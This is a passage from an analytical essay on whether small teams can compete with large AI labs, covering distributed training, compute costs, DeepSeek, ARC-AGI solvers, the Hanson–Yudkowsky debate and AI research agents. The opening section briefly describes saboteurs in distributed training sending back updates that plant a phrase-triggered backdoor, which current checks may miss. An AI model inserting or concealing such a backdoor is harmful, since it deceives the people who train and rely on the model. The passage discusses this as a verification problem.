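A few SETI@home volunteers faked results even though the only reward was credit on a scoreboard. When a network pays for work, people can earn money by claiming to have done training they skipped. A saboteur might also do the work and then send back changes that damage the model.

If a training project gave every job to two computers, as SETI@home did at first, it would need 3.5 million cards instead of 1.7 million. Even then, two computers that both did the job correctly might return different results, because small rounding differences can grow over many steps.

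Scientists who simulate molecules had the same trouble with BOINC. Anderson recalls that two computers could produce widely different but equally correct results. Michela Taufer, who created the first BOINC project, dealt with this by having the server compare results only from machines of the same type. A training network could do the same, but it would have to find a match for every unusual combination of hardware and software.

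Covenant AI has a test that takes less computing to check whether an update improves the model, but it can miss an update that helps with ordinary text while teaching the model to misbehave when it sees a particular phrase. Gensyn says an open network needs a way to check all training tasks without relying on a single party, and that this will take "deep work in cryptography". A project could avoid much of the problem by accepting only people it trusts, but it would have fewer machines.

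### Rules for large data centres

Governments could help distributed projects by restricting their larger competitors. Some regulations apply only to models whose training exceeds a certain number of FLOP, and a government could enforce a limit most easily at large data centres. If such a rule stopped frontier runs from growing, networks that grew 20-fold a year would close a 1,000-fold gap in about 2.3 years, though they would need resources closer to Bitcoin's than to Folding@home's. Kryś and colleagues note that a network with no central operator would also be hard to shut down, and that a developer could split a run between several cloud providers to avoid attention. They still expect the largest companies to lead, partly because those companies can adopt any training method that the networks invent. Rules on chips could also affect the networks, since most of the larger ones use data-centre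 hardware. The computing-policy researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz similarly argued in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that governments can keep track of the companies capable of frontier training, because only about a dozen own enough data-centre capacity, even if the training is spread across many sites. In the same article, Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, called frontier training on ordinary computers almost impossible, but said that reinforcement learning, which needs less communication, made the future much harder to predict.

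## Whether ideas or resources decide who is first

If volunteers can't match the companies' computing power, a project with little money needs a better idea. Small groups have beaten much richer ones several times in the last fifteen years. How far these cases support the small-team view depends on how many people did the work, what it cost and whose earlier work they used:

| | People | Computing for the final result | What they built on |
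|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 3 | Two gaming cards for under a week | Known methods and a public collection of labelled photographs |
| The transformer (2017) | 8 | Eight data-centre chips for three and a half days | Earlier research on machine translation |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | Well over 100 | 2,048 data-centre chips for under two months | The transformer and years of published research |
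| Tiny Recursive Model (2025) | 1 | Four data-centre chips for about three days | A model another group had published a few months earlier |
| Johan Land's puzzle solver (2026) | 1 | About $2,400 of paid access for one full test | Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic |

### AlexNet and the transformer

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered AlexNet in a contest to name the objects in photographs. With five guesses per photograph, it missed the right answer 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. They trained it on gaming graphics cards that cost roughly $500 each. The type of network and the training method were both decades old. The researchers' main achievement was to make both run fast on these cards, so that they could train a much larger network in a reasonable time.

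This is the best historical case for a small team, because the three of them both had the idea and set the record. But they needed over a million photographs that the ImageNet project had paid online workers to label. Google bought their start-up in 2013 and won the contest in 2014, and Microsoft won it in 2015.

In 2012, someone with a good idea and a thousand dollars could set a record. At peak speed, the two cards could have done about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in six days, less than a ten-millionth of the estimate for GPT-4.

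Eight people working at Google introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). They designed it mainly to translate text, and training their largest model took about 670 chip-hours, or around $1,300 at $2 an hour. Google published the design, OpenAI used it for its first GPT model the following year, and OpenAI eventually paid to turn it into the leading system, GPT-4. That model took nearly a million times as much computing as the translation model. Several of the eight later founded start-ups, but none of those became a frontier developer.

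A team that kept its idea secret wouldn't lose it this way, but it would have to raise the money for the large version itself while showing investors little of what they were paying for.

### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company that grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer. In early 2025 many people concluded from its models that anyone with a few million dollars could now match the leading developers. The figure they quoted comes from *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which breaks it down like this:

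| Stage of training | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict 14.8 trillion tokens of text | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Learning to handle longer documents | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Learning to follow instructions and other finishing work | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

The $2 is an assumed rental price, but DeepSeek used its own cluster of 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. If the chips cost about $30,000 each, the cluster cost about $60 million.

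DeepSeek said its total excludes earlier research and experiments in which its staff trained models without some part or some kind of data to see whether it mattered. The total also excludes salaries. If the final run made up the same share of research computing as Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI and the two Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, DeepSeek's research computing would have cost between $25 million and $56 million. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* mentions outside estimates for V3 ranging from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars.

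The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that trains fully open models, avoided giving a single dollar figure for this reason. *Olmo 3* (2025) instead reports how many days each stage took. One later stage needed only about 18 hours for a full set of trial runs but took several days because the cluster was unstable. Even this timetable mostly covers following a recipe the researchers had already worked out.

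DeepSeek made R1, the model that made it famous, by training V3 further, through trial and error, to reason through problems at length. This further training cost even less than V3 did: $294,000, or about 12 days on 512 chips at $2 per chip-hour. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* points out that this is on top of the roughly $6 million for V3.

DeepSeek's engineering was very good, but V3 still took roughly as much compute to train as scaling laws predict. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard formulas to V3's size and predicts 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 2.5 million chip-hours, fairly close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. V3 was cheap largely because the run used little compute by frontier standards, about a seventh of the estimate for GPT-4. V3 is a mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the network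 works on each token, so it takes far less compute to train than its 671 billion parameters suggest.

DeepSeek also knew what to aim for, because OpenAI had released o1, a model trained to reason at length, four months before R1. OpenAI kept its method secret, so DeepSeek had to work one out, but it could be confident that a working method existed. DeepSeek is good evidence that a company with strong researchers and tens of millions of dollars can follow the leaders closely. But it released its reasoning model after OpenAI, even though its budget and staff were much larger than anything Yudkowsky proposed in 2000.

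### One author and seven million parameters

The Tiny Recursive Model is much closer to what supporters of small teams have in mind. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) reported that this network, with 7 million parameters, beat several of the largest language models on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, earlier tests from the makers of ARC-AGI-3. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and gets two attempts to apply it to a new grid.

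A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and an early mistake can spoil the rest. The Tiny Recursive Model keeps revising a complete answer:

1. It starts with the puzzle, a first guess at the answer and a block of numbers that serves as scratch paper.
2. A network with only two layers updates the scratch paper six times, using the puzzle and the current guess.
3. The same network uses the scratch paper to revise the guess.
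4. Three rounds of this make one improvement step, and the model takes up to 16 of them.

The Tiny Recursive Model scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2. DeepSeek-R1, which has nearly 100,000 times as many parameters, scored 15.8% and 1.3%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.0% and 4.9%. Grok 4 did much better, with 66.7% and 16.0%. Training the small model for these puzzles took about 288 chip-hours, which would cost less than $600 at $2 an hour.

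The work also depended on other people's ideas and machines. Jolicoeur-Martineau, who works at a Samsung laboratory in Montreal, was simplifying the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which another group had published earlier that year. Canadian research institutes provided computing resources. Although the training was cheap, McGovern (2025) pointed out in *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* that it used far more computing than the organisers of that year's ARC Prize contest allowed entrants.

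The model can do very little apart from these puzzles. It can't hold a conversation, and it gives only one answer to each question, even if several would be right. The version that did best on very hard Sudokus (87.4%) solved none of the mazes. For ARC-AGI, the model learns a separate set of numbers for each puzzle, so it must train on a puzzle's worked examples before attempting it. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) asks whether the scores reflect general reasoning, or familiarity with the data set combined with a lot of computing at test time.

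There is also no obvious way to turn Jolicoeur-Martineau's model into something larger. Doubling the number of layers lowered its Sudoku score to 79.5%, probably because the bigger network memorised its few training examples. A rich company couldn't have overtaken her simply by making the model bigger, which is encouraging for small teams, but she couldn't have improved it that way either.

Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) tried to improve it in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* by replacing the guess and the scratch paper with a single block of numbers, some of which change quickly and some slowly. Their version scored 5.4 points higher on ARC-AGI-1 and 0.5 points higher on ARC-AGI-2. A year after the original, they were still testing on Sudoku, mazes and similar puzzles.

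*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes an even smaller system, CompressARC, which two people built. It has 76,000 parameters and starts from nothing on every puzzle. It takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on one RTX 4070, an ordinary gaming card, and solves 20% of ARC-AGI-1's evaluation puzzles. Someone could do this research at home. The contest's organisers gave their $50,000 first prize for papers to the Tiny Recursive Model. They thought that engineering was now the main obstacle to higher scores in contests like theirs, but that reaching those scores as efficiently as people do would take new scientific ideas. Small teams have the best chance at solving the efficiency problem, but nobody knows whether AGI depends on it.

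### Johan Land's puzzle solver

In February 2026 the top verified score on ARC-AGI-2 belonged to one man. Johan Land, an independent researcher, had reached 72.9%, while the next two entries had about 54%. Land (2026) explains in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* how his system works:

1. It asks commercial AI models to solve the puzzle up to 29 times. Some attempts see the grids as text, some see them as pictures, and some write a program that turns one grid into the other.
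2. If the early attempts agree, it skips most of the rest to save money.
3. Three AI judges each read all the attempts, including the reasoning, and choose the two most promising answers.
4. The two answers with the most support become the system's two guesses.

The judges are there because the most popular answer to a hard puzzle is often wrong. On one puzzle, twelve attempts agreed on one wrong answer, eight agreed on another, and only one attempt was right. The judges included the right answer in their choices. In a test on 167 public problems, using judges instead of a simple vote produced seven more correct answers.

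OpenAI's GPT-5.2 made 21 of the 29 attempts, Google's Gemini 3 made seven and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 made one. All three judges were also GPT-5.2. Land contributed a clever way of combining models that three of the richest AI developers had trained. His work is strong evidence that one person can design a record-breaking system, but it is no evidence either way on whether one person could do it without those developers.

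He also depended on their service, and about 84% of his requests to GPT-5.2 failed during the public test because of usage limits, timeouts and server errors. In the official test, a privacy setting at OpenAI prevented the models from running and correcting their own programs. The official run cost $38.99 per puzzle, roughly 20 times as much as using GPT-5.2 alone, which scored 52.9%.

Poetiq, a start-up, had used a similar approach to raise Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%, at nearly 40 times the cost. Chollet and colleagues expect the model companies to build general improvements of this kind into their own products. Land noted that after he submitted his system, newer models narrowed his lead before he had written it up. A small team can set a record this way but probably couldn't keep it, because the companies can use the same method on models they haven't released yet.

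### Scoring the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

It is easy to choose cases that suit either side, so it helps to look at predictions people made in advance. In 2023 a contributor to the discussion forum LessWrong went through the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, looking for predictions that the following 15 years had put to the test. For each one, the scorer asked which man's followers would have been more surprised by what happened. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* lists five fairly clear results:

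| Yudkowsky's prediction | Who did better | The scorer's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cyc, a huge database of facts entered by hand, is a dead end | Yudkowsky | Hanson thought Cyc was promising, but modern AI makes no use of it |
| AI will arrive before anyone can scan a brain and run it on a computer | Yudkowsky, slightly | AI has advanced and brain scanning hasn't, though both men were very unsure of the dates |
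| AIs will find it hard to share what they have learned | Hanson | Researchers routinely reuse parts of one network in another |
| Improvements to one AI project won't help the others much | Hanson | Nearly everyone now uses similar designs |
| Better algorithms will matter much more than more computing | Hanson | Training runs grew enormously, and most progress depended on it |

The last result matters most for the choice between a small team and a large budget. Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind about as capable as a person's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. Hanson thought most successes came when hardware got cheap enough to "implement old methods more vigorously", which describes AlexNet well. Even Keen Technologies, John Carmack's small AGI company, needed a machine that the scorer compares to the best supercomputers of 2008.

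The scorer was unwilling to pick a winner in some other disputes. Yudkowsky expected about ten insights, or perhaps only one or two, to separate the AI of the time from human-level AI, while Hanson expected a great many small improvements. Sam Altman has said that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 in hundreds of small ways, which seems closer to Hanson's view. A commenter replied that the transformer was one simple idea, and bet that somebody would soon match GPT-4 with a short, clean program. Both views could be right if the first system to reach some ability depends on many small fixes and somebody finds a simple version later, but in that case a large organisation would get there first.

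Overall, the scorer thought Hanson had done a little better. Many readers disagreed:

- **Sharing.** Several commenters would have given this one to Yudkowsky. Researchers can merge two language models by averaging their parameters only if the models started out as the same model, and developers usually train new ones from scratch. Others replied that one model can learn from another's answers, as hobbyists' models were already doing with GPT-4's.
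- **Computing.** One commenter imagined sending either a shipment of H100s or the transformer paper back to 2008. He thought researchers would get much further with the paper, because they spend most of their time working out what to try.
- **Hanson's own record.** Hanson admired Cyc because he expected intelligence to need a great deal of hand-built knowledge. On this reading, he should have been very surprised that a simple network trained to predict text could do so many different things.

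The thought experiment about 2008 is a good argument, but the scorer had a fair answer. OpenAI measured a 44-fold gain in efficiency for image recognition, while the computing used in the largest training runs grew more than 10,000-fold from 2012 to 2020. Most of that growth came from higher spending, which a small team couldn't have matched.

The scorer chose which predictions to count and admitted to skimming parts of the debate, so a narrow win for Hanson doesn't mean much. One commenter's summary seems about right to me. It says Yudkowsky was right that AI would come fairly soon and be very general, and Hanson was right about computing, capital and large projects that sell their products to the world. Neither point settles their main disagreement, which was whether an AI that improves itself would leave everyone else behind.

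### Whether AI researchers bring back the small team

A small team's most obvious weakness is having few people, but AI systems can now do some of the work. Land used them to write his code and compare possible designs, while he chose the strategy and judged the results. He found this an effective way for one person to build a complicated system.

The large companies report much bigger effects. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work. Anthropic also reported about 30,000 agents working at once. In the same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. OpenAI added that "people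 still set our research priorities".

OpenAI and Anthropic reported these figures themselves, and both have a commercial interest in appearing to be ahead. Anthropic also used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude was leading. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) noted that a person still had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

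If the 26% is accurate, and Claude did that part of the work instantly while everything else took as long as before, research would go only about a third faster. If AI did 95% of the work instantly, research would go 20 times faster. The last few tasks that need a person therefore largely determine how fast research goes. Yudkowsky's feedback loop stays weak as long as people have to do a large part of each cycle.

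Waiting for experiments can slow research in the same way. An agent can write the code for a training run in minutes, but the run takes days or weeks of chip time. With a thousand AI researchers, the team with $10 million from the earlier example would have many more ideas to choose from and would probably choose better ones, but it could still afford only about 300 tests, and fewer after paying for the researchers.

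AI agents that do research need computing power too. If an agent cost only $1 an hour to run, 30,000 of them working around the clock would cost about $260 million a year. A project can therefore replace most of its staff with AI and still need a very large budget. Small teams used to have little computing power, because an organisation that could pay for the machines could also pay for hundreds of researchers and needed them. If AI does most of the research, a small team may be able to use a large amount of computing power.

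A small team with few computers would benefit most if the missing idea takes little computing power to test, as Byrnes expects. Today's AI agents may be least helpful with that kind of idea. Chollet and colleagues argued in January 2026 that AI can reliably automate work when its training covered the subject and something can check the answers. Competitive programming fits, since a computer can run each program to see whether it works. Making a language model slightly better at predicting text also fits, because researchers can see at once from the loss whether a change has worked. A completely new theory of learning might give no measurable results until it was nearly finished. Chollet and colleagues thought that machines capable of such innovation were "firmly within the realm of science fiction", though AI has improved a great deal since then.

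Three other ARC Prize winners built a small self-improving system called SOAR. It has a language model write solutions to puzzles, then trains the model on those attempts so that it writes better ones. This raised the performance of open models on ARC-AGI-1 by up to 52%. The training made the models better at solving puzzles, but not at inventing programs like SOAR, which a seed AI would have to do.

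If agents become good at finding new ideas, a small team could rent them, but the companies that own them would have more and could use the newest versions first. Anthropic could assign 1% of its 30,000 agents, or 300, to unfashionable theories of the brain. To be first, an outside team would need to have picked a direction that the companies still thought was not worth even 1% of their agents.

AI agents that do research may therefore help small teams inside large companies more than independent ones. A dozen people directing tens of thousands of agents could design the first AGI, much as Carmack imagined, but still need one of the world's largest data centres to build it.
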